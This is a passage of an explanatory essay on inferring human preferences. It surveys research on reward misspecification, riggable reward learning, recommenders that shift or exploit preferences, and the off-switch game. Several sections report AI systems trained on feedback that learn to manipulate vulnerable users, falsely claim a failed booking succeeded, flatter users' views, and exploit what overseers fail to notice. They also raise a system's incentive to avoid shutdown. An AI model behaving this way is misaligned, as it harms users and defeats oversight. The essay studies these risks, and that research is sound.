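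Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more detailed assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. On this view, a shopper who compares three phones out of three hundred is saving effort, and her choice is still evidence of what she values. A list of known biases would miss any that psychologists haven't discovered, whereas resource rationality limits in advance which kinds of mistakes a system may attribute to people. For example, it would rule out a planner that works hard to find the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt one version, which explains biases as good solutions to problems in an ancestral environment. They think it is extremely difficult to apply, and they object that human goals are not evolution's goals.

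Language models offer a less principled way to supply shared human psychology. A model trained on human writing has learned from many explanations of why people do things, so it is unlikely to produce the hypothesis that the calendar user declines meetings because she loves them. This training probably prevents the strangest hypotheses, but it also gives the model the writers' assumptions, which may not fit a user from another culture.

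If we know that a person is rational, data from several environments reduces the ambiguity about what they want. It doesn't help if we don't know how they plan, because a planner that always acts against its own wants, and whose wants are the reverse of a rational person's, behaves the same as that person in every environment.

Speech becomes useful evidence of what a user wants once the system assumes that people usually mean what they say. Without that assumption, the system can't take her word that she wants her mornings free, because speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants. The assumption is still normative, but it is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human bias.

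The blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using what a person says to find out which influences on her choices she rejects. An influence counts as a bias only if she would agree that it is one. Procrastination often counts, as does a prejudice she wishes she didn't have. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy will choose a different slice if the host removes the largest. This departs from textbook rationality, but it isn't a bias, because she would defend both choices. The proposal still needs a rule for weighing what people say about their choices against the choices themselves. The post gives priority to the higher-level preference but says it isn't clear how a finer weighting would work.

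The planner argument shows that a system can't learn what people want from behaviour alone. In practice, designers already build in assumptions that prevent a system from concluding that people want the reverse of what they choose. The greater practical danger is an assumption that is roughly right but fails in particular cases.

### Which mistakes in the choice model matter

Skalse and Abate studied how wrong a choice model can be before it leads to the wrong reward function, assuming unlimited data. They compared three common models: perfect choice, the noisy-rational model, and maximum causal entropy, in which the person seeks reward but also gains something from varying her actions.

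| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Noisy-rational | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on variety |

The noisy-rational model can tolerate more error in its account of how people choose if the system only needs to know which behaviour is best. The model then only requires that the person's best action in every situation is also the one she takes most often. A model that assumes perfect choice doesn't tolerate such errors, which supports the field's move away from assuming that people never make mistakes.

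With unlimited data, a system that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 infers that preferences are a fifth as strong as they really are, but it ranks them correctly. Overestimating β did more damage when the calendar assistant had seen only one refusal.

The guarantee doesn't apply when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a woman would rather be asleep at eleven but opens a video app on five nights out of seven. Her most frequent choice is the worse one, so watching her for another year would only make a noisy-rational system more certain that she prefers the videos.

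Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the errors can be. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies alike and at most 1. If the system has even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what each action leads to, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, which they regard as a very large error.

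The café example shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect. If the café's bonus is raised to 1,000, then at a discount factor of 0.9, entering adds 900 and leaving subtracts 900. A system that assumes 0.9 could therefore settle on this reward function without contradicting anything it saw. But if the commuter's real discount factor is 0.89, leaving subtracts only 890 for her. The café then appears to be worth 10 points, perhaps enough to send her on a long detour.

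Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 units will choose tea 50.25% of the time at β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75%. A system would need about 160,000 choices to tell them apart with 98% reliability. But a mistake about such a weak preference would hardly matter to either person. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't reflect this, because it adjusts every reward function to a common size before comparing them.

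These are worst-case results, and a system that treated a hidden bonus of 1,000 as implausible would avoid the café error. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions could help, provided the true one is among them. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in experiments with misspecified models, but smaller ones as the models became more accurate. Improving a model of human choice is therefore worthwhile, even though no model will be exact.

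### Options the person never noticed

Inferring a preference from a choice also requires knowing which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

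Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to her preferring either packet by 1 unit. At β = 1, five such purchases raise the probability that she prefers the expensive packet from 0.50 to 0.99. If the robot's model included the fact that she had seen only that packet, the probability would stay at 0.50, since she would have bought it under either hypothesis.

Other mistakes about the options are harmless on average. Suppose a person demonstrates a route to a robot, and the robot correctly believes that the best route was among her options. The robot tends to draw too strong a conclusion if it thinks she had fewer options than she did, and too weak a one if it thinks she had more. She would demonstrate the same route with either set of options, so swapping her actual options with those the robot assumes turns a case in which the error hurts into one in which it helps equally. Freedman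 and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero if both cases are equally likely. In their simulations, the average loss was 0.04 when the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 when it assumed too many. A negative loss means that the robot did better than it would have with the correct set.

The worst mistakes occurred when the person couldn't demonstrate the best route and the robot's list of possible routes left out some of her real options. In one simulated grid, she had two bad routes and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot compared her route only with shorter ones that crossed even less lava, and inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava. The average loss for this kind of mistake was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the list contained all her real options plus the best route, which she still couldn't demonstrate, the average loss was 0.23.

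Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a longer list. That would have prevented the lava error but not the peanut error, where the robot's list was already too long. The simulations used 24 randomly generated cases for each kind of mistake, so they show what can happen but not how often people's real oversights cause it. Instead of lengthening the list, a designer could ask the shopper whether she saw the cheaper packet.

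### Habit and temptation

A person may notice every option, choose freely and still regret the choice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who has put out a bowl of potato chips. A guest has eaten nearly all the chips. The host may think the guest wants more, when she is hoping someone will move the bowl.

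Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other thinks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each video, the impulsive side keeps her watching with probability *p*. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides. It wants another video with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, further videos bring it no benefit. If *v* is the average value of a video she still wants and *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead, these assumptions imply:

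videos per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net value to her = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The last term in each line comes from videos she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8:

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching | Videos per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 8 if she visits | −0.5 |

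In the last row, the thoughtful side sees that a visit would do her more harm than good, so she stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to nothing, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

Suppose instead that impulse plays no part and the platform finds videos that hold her real interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.80 to 0.83. She again watches six videos instead of five, but this time the value to her rises from 2.5 to 3.0. An A/B test that counts videos gives the same result for this improvement as for the change that lowered the value to 1.5. The platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so the error comes entirely from how it interprets their behaviour.

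Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. That fits the model, but it could have other causes, such as advertising or what other users post. The model also doesn't imply that everything people consume eagerly is bad for them. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad, and even tempting content may be worth having. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using small amounts of additional data to tell these kinds of content apart. For example, a video app might ask some users the next morning whether they were glad they had watched.

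Giving priority to people's considered preferences over their impulses is also a normative assumption. Someone who planned to study but spent the evening laughing at videos with her sister may decide afterwards that the plan was the mistake, so a platform that always favoured plans would misjudge her too.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal of inferring preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, so preferences are not basic facts for a system to discover. Someone deciding between a better-paid job and one near her parents may have no fixed rate at which she trades money against family, but a reward function assigns her one. Preferences also change with time and context, and it isn't clear what serving a person's preferences means when those she has at work conflict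 with those she has at home. And a preference isn't acceptable just because someone has it, since some people want to harm others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow the standards for a good assistant that the people affected by its work agree on. For example, a good human secretary wouldn't spread rumours about a colleague, even if the boss enjoyed them. They still see a use for learned reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything that matters on a single scale. Choosing a route by time and number of junctions is probably such a task.

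A defender of preference inference could reply that a good assistant must know what the person wants, so changing the target doesn't remove the problem. A calendar assistant can't work out from the standards of its role whether this user minds early meetings. A defender can also stop representing preferences as a single number and let them be incomplete, leaving the two jobs unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend such models.

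This reply is persuasive about the need for inference, but even on this view, satisfying inferred preferences is only part of the job. The assistant should treat its guess about early meetings as information for doing the job well, and the standards of the job may sometimes forbid acting on it. If she hasn't yet formed a preference, more data can't reveal one, and the assistant would do better to help her think the choice through.

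### How often language models misjudge their users

*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people construct preferences, and tested models with simulated users who needed help choosing an item. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, when the user's needs were still unclear. In a fifth of its questions, it asked the user to confirm something they had already stated clearly. Smaller models used all their turns but did little research into the available items.

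Language models also miss preferences they have evidence for. *CUPID* (2025) gave models a user's earlier conversations and asked them to infer the preference that applied to a new request. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's inferences that were right with the share of the relevant details it found. No model scored above 60%, and most scored below 50%. Even when the models saw only the relevant conversations, fewer than 70% of the details they inferred were correct. In 100 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, the models had focused on the wrong context, invented preferences or fallen back on common sense. Newer models may do better.

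Other tests from 2025 had mixed results. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, although their success varied widely between tasks. *UserBench* (2025) found that models uncovered few preferences, and especially few of those they could learn only by asking. Some models that learned what the user wanted still failed to use it in their recommendations.

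Real users' complaints are another source of evidence. In *UXBench* (2026), misunderstood intent accounted for 11.5% of 1,000 badly rated cases, well behind wordiness at 34.3%. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, attributed 13.2% of complaints to misunderstood intent. Both figures are shares of failures, so neither measures how often assistants misunderstand people. If users rated one reply in twenty badly, 11.5% of those would be about 0.6% of all replies. Complaints also leave out misjudgements that users never notice. If an assistant stops suggesting morning meetings without explanation, the user may not know that it has made an assumption about her.

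*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats such unstated assumptions as a separate kind of error, which an assistant makes when it bases a reply on a guess about the user's preference without saying that it is a guess. The benchmark also penalises asking about something the user has already answered. An assistant can often avoid both errors by acting on its best guess and mentioning it. For example, it could tell the calendar user that it has kept Tuesday morning free because she declined the last three morning meetings. She can then correct the guess without answering a question first.

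## How a learner can change the preferences it is learning

A correction like that helps as long as the assistant's score doesn't depend on which preference the user turns out to have. But suppose its designer scores it by how well it satisfies whatever preferences it attributes to her. The assistant can then score higher by steering her towards a preference that is easy to satisfy, or by collecting evidence in a way that makes it look as if she has one.

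*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than reminding them to eat well. If it soothes Alice's worries, she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. The assistant inferred her preferences correctly at every stage, so a better choice model wouldn't have prevented this.

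### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed systems that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that turns everything the system has done and seen into probabilities for the candidate reward functions. Averaging over what might happen under a given policy gives:

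expected reward function = Σ P(history given the policy) × P(*R* given the history) × *R*

The sum is over all histories and all candidate reward functions *R*. If the result depends on the policy, the process is riggable, because the system can push its conclusion in a chosen direction. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the system's control fix the probability of each reward function, so that the system's observations are only evidence about those facts.

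In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking pays off more easily, so pursuing it is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", while pursuing medicine is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable | Uninfluenceable |
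|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Yes | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child should still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though this means giving up a point with certainty to get the convenient answer.

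When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't change the odds of hearing "banker" by choosing which parent to ask. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's career depends on which one the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a system can't shift an average that depends only on facts it doesn't control. As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This substitute process can look strange. In the example of the independent parents, if both would answer "banker", it sets the right goal as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

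An unriggable learning process is therefore weak protection. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best plan is to swap the rewards and lose.

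Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid. The learner could walk to money (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) or either parent, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual learner, which pursued the career the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her.

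| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own reckoning | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row shows a learner that avoids learning. It can already predict that both parents will say "doctor", but its rule keeps the two careers at even odds until it asks, so it avoids the parents and takes the money, which counts as half of 10. Only a spoken answer counts, so the ordinary learner in the first row wastes steps asking a question whose answer it can predict. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer.

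A calendar assistant could do the same through its choice of wording. Suppose it treats the user's reply as final and scores 10 for satisfying a wish for free mornings, which is simple, but 1 for satisfying a wish to see less of her colleague. "Shall I keep your mornings free?" gets a "yes" 79% of the time, so its expected score is 0.79 × 10 + 0.21 × 1 ≈ 8.1. A neutral question that produced the same wish half the time would score 5.5. The leading question scores higher because its wording makes the user more likely to express the wish that is easier to satisfy.

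The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a system told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone will write the reward in an hour, the system can write its own instead. If the instruction refers to what would have been written had nobody switched the system on, forging a note achieves nothing. But someone has to define that hypothetical situation, and the system has to estimate it correctly. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That includes any assistant whose user can change her mind, so designers can rarely have both full protection and ordinary correction.

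### Which self should count

In the career example, the child's conclusion changes while everyone's wishes stay the same. To describe people whose wishes do change, Carroll and colleagues include the person's state of mind in the situation that the system acts on. Each state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another.

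The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. He originally rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further video at 100. If the videos stop, he returns to his original view. Suppose he rates seeing nothing at 0, and a system adds up his ratings at each step, using his preferences at the time. Showing videos constantly then totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so any such system that plans at least three steps ahead can be expected to convert him.

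Judging everything by Bob's final preferences makes this worse. The converted Bob approves even of the first video, so the system's best plan is to convert him even if there is only one step. Judging by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking the videos. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best plan is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he later changes his mind.

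A system could instead use the preferences the user would have had without it. This also fails in some cases, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Without an assistant, he never pursues poetry and keeps wanting to be a poet. An assistant that serves either his initial preferences or the ones he would have had without it will push him into poetry, where he loses 10 points at every step and wishes he had never started.

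The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, and finds a cost to each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing people can pay if it makes them easier to please |
| The person at the end | The objections of earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become fixed, and the later self may be miserable |
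| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't aim at improvement beyond that, and can still do harm |
| The person at each moment, but only under plans that leave their preferences as they would have been | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and serving that version may still change the person |
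| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

Current methods favor the preferences people have at particular times, even if their designers never considered which times should count. Recommenders trained on long-term engagement come closest to counting a user's preferences at each moment, because each click reflects the user's mood at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to counting a person's final preferences, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

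The mathematics doesn't determine which answer is right, so someone has to make a moral judgement about the particular change. If Bob's numbers stayed the same but the videos were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, many people would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retelling their example, and conclude that the structure of a problem may not determine what counts as good behaviour.

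### Planning further ahead

Limiting a system to the near future prevents slow manipulation, but not influence that brings an immediate reward. A system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, and can't carry out any manipulation that takes longer than that. But clickbait gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

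They also proved that a long horizon can itself give a system an incentive to change a person's preferences. Suppose the person can change in only one way and can't change back, and the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it. A system that plans far enough ahead, and judges each moment by the preferences the person has then, will cause the change, however much the person dislikes it at first. A designer therefore can't remove the incentive just by adjusting the horizon.

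### Recommenders with a limit on influence

Some earlier work tried to limit how far a recommender may shift people's preferences. An extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), introduced the idea of a "safe policy", which defines a range of behaviour that designers believe to be safe. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that a company could run before releasing a new recommender.

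The company first trains a model to predict how users' preferences will change, using records of what they saw and chose. It then simulates those users under the new recommender and under one that picks items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective adds up three values for each chosen item: its value to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been under random recommendations. A recommender that changes people so that they enjoy its content scores well only on the first of these.

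Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, and scored the recommenders in the same three ways:

| Values used to score the recommendations | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
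| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender had the most engaged users, but its choices would have had slightly negative value by those users' earlier preferences. Adding the two terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The sum of 16.05 is also less impressive than it looks, because the recommender with the added terms was trained on that sum.

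Carroll and colleagues also tested the method in a harder case, where the company has to estimate how preferences change. A recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users still scored 15.52, against 3.36 for one trained in the same way without the added terms. The learned model overestimated the sum for the ordinary long-term recommender, giving 8.91 when the true value was 6.33, but still ranked that recommender below the constrained one. These results are encouraging for the procedure, but they provide little evidence about how often real recommenders shift preferences. The simulated users were built to become more predictable when their tastes moved to certain places, which gave the recommender an incentive to move them there.

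Researchers also need to choose the baseline carefully. A stream of random recommendations is itself unusual, and comparing against it would count someone as having drifted even if a good recommender had broadened their tastes.

### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

A system can also gain from a person's weaknesses without changing her preferences at all. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a service that picks one video a day from a thousand and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what people value, such as its story, and five that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching susceptibilities. The chance that she finishes a video depends on how well it fits both:

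P(watches to the end) = exp(−*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the squared distance between the video and her preferences, and *b* is the squared distance between its tricks and her susceptibilities. Only the first matters to her welfare. Watching is worth 10 − 100*a* to her, compared with 0 for whatever else she might have done. Two invented videos show the conflict:

| | *a* | *b* | Chance that she finishes it | Value to her |
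|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good film with few tricks | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
| A dull film with tricks that suit her | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A service that maximises completed videos will pick the dull film. Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users and averaged the results. When the service had full information about its users and maximised completions, they finished about 77% of videos and got an average value of about −2.4. When it always picked the video they would most prefer, they finished only about 46% but got an average value of about +3.

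Gorman and Armstrong also tested services that started with partial information about their users. A service given only users' preferences kept people watching as well as one given only their irrationalities, but did them less harm at the start. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an algorithm with information about human irrationalities is more dangerous than one with information about human values, and that systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases and using them to infer values from behaviour.

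That advice is hard to follow, because a designer who wants to serve the woman who opens a video app at eleven has to represent her weakness somehow, or the system will treat it as a preference. The simulation also gives a reason to focus on the service's objective instead. The advantage of starting with preferences faded as the service observed its users, and every service that maximised completed videos drifted towards the same −2.4. The service that gave users +3 had a different objective from the worst one. Withholding a list of weaknesses from a badly designed recommender only delays the harm, since it will learn them from what people watch.

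### Training on thumbs-up

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. They labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated bad, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the cycle several times.

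The conversations covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different openings. The simulated users rewarded replies as some real people might, and the model changed accordingly:

| Situation | What the users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
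| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Replies that followed a pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, which supports the earlier point that short horizons don't prevent manipulation.

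In the most important experiment, which used the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues made only a minority of users reward the therapist for encouraging a harmful urge, since it is unrealistic to suppose that everyone would. They wrote hints of gullibility or dependence into these users' backgrounds. Even when the minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, as long as something there distinguished them from other users.

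A simplified calculation shows why treating even a small minority differently can raise a system's average score. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement a score of 1 and sound advice a score of −1, and that everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice averages 1. The extra 0.04 is a tiny gain for the developer, and all of the harm falls on a few people.

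Standard safeguards did not reliably help. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but the harmful behaviour barely fell. The model scored better on safety tests, which would falsely reassure a developer. They also used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model switched from falsely claiming success to subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Tests that leave out susceptible users will miss behaviour aimed at them.

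When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply. A kindly explanation is therefore poor evidence that a reply is harmless.

The study shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often deployed assistants behave this way. It had no real users, partly because experimenting on them would have raised ethical problems, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with the harmful first experience was unrealistic. The models were also small by later standards, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The paper cites one study with real evaluators, by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding answers.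 Paid evaluators are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

An assistant loses that protection if it remembers its users or draws on a general user model, because it then has the cues it needs to treat each user differently. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could even unintentionally train an assistant, through its memory, to behave harmfully with that user alone.

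Personalisation had weak effects on Reddit, as did hidden persuasion in Kalla's experiment. These results count against the idea that a system can persuade anyone of anything once it has learned about them. But neither experiment tested a system that kept training on people's reactions, and telling people what they already want to hear is easier than changing their minds.

### Teachers, friends and legitimate influence

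Teachers, friends and therapists change what people want too, and we often thank them for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand. They are also readier to accept a medical treatment when a doctor describes the same odds in terms of survival instead of mortality. If choices and wording have these effects, even a calendar assistant that only asks questions and books meetings will change its user's preferences a little, and a designer could prevent all influence only by not providing the assistant.

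The objection is right that change alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it doesn't follow that a machine may do anything a teacher may do. A good teacher may want pupils to become harder to please, and doesn't choose subjects according to which would earn the best ratings. The assistant in Alice's story changed her because her old preferences were lowering its score. A designer needs a test that allows the teacher's kind of influence and rules out the assistant's.

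The strictest candidate is the last answer in the table of selves, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. It allows influence only if every version of the person who could result finds the system at least as good as inaction. A maths tutor might pass if the pupil would not prefer to go without the lessons, either before or after taking them. Alice's assistant fails because her first self objects. But the piano lessons also fail, and Kanwal and Tran complain that the test would often recommend doing nothing.

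They propose five constraints instead:

- The system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- The person should not reject what happened when looking back on it.
- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- The factual errors behind the person's preferences should not grow.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

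The third is the easiest to turn into a calculation. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline, then limits each distance and their total. For example, if a user's taste for very short videos would stay at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 but rises to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 with an app, the distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30. The app would pass a limit of 0.20 on each step but fail a limit of 0.25 on the total. The baseline can itself include influence. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, which answers the objection about teachers. For someone with an addiction, they accept that the course her preferences are already on may be the wrong baseline.

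Some of these constraints would fail if used alone. The second depends on the person's answer at the end, so a fully converted Bob would satisfy it. It needs the third to limit how much his preferences can change and the fourth to prevent false beliefs from changing them. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits or most of the measurements, and they haven't tested the scheme on people.

A forum post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, suggests looking for manipulation by checking whether the values people end up with depend on small details of the system's objective. If the system is only learning, they shouldn't depend much on those details. A designer could raise the score for satisfying a wish for free mornings and check whether more users then come to want free mornings. If they do, the system is producing the wish. The post adds that this test can fail because a system might turn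 people into "yes-men" who agree to whatever it suggests. It would do so under almost any objective, so changing the scores would reveal nothing.

It may be more practical to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences should change, and suggest adding this. A user who wants to become a morning person could ask her assistant to book early meetings for a month, even if she complains. She would be more like a pupil who has signed up for lessons than like Bob. This doesn't settle every conflict, because Alice also gave her instructions in advance and later wanted to withdraw them. But the assistant could have asked her at the start how she might cancel the rule, for example by repeating her request to cancel a day later, when she was no longer hungry.

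## When the system's guesses are about its overseers

When Alice asks her assistant to drop the rule about unhealthy food, she is overseeing it, because she is checking and redirecting its work. The operators and developers who oversee an assistant are also its principals, so a system that serves them will form hypotheses about them too. Suppose the company that runs the calendar assistant employs a reviewer who marks its weekly summaries. From her marks, the assistant can learn that she dislikes double bookings, but also which mistakes she notices, which summaries she rewards and what she would forbid. The assistant could use this knowledge to take more care where nobody checks, or to please the reviewer without doing the job any better. How it uses the knowledge depends largely on what it is trying to achieve and how sure it is that it has understood the goal.

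### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a hopeful answer, which later papers call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching the human.

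The robot always works to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning might adopt her reward function and try to get coffee for itself.

The game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but both can increase the reward the players earn. In the paper's example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects her to act as if alone learns from this only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each,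 worth 50. Her own items are then worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less than two paperclips, but the robot's items are worth 3.2 more.

People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently from people who are just doing a task. A system that ignores this will misread them.

### Why a system would leave its off switch alone

A system that is certain of its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act without permission, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to defer is:

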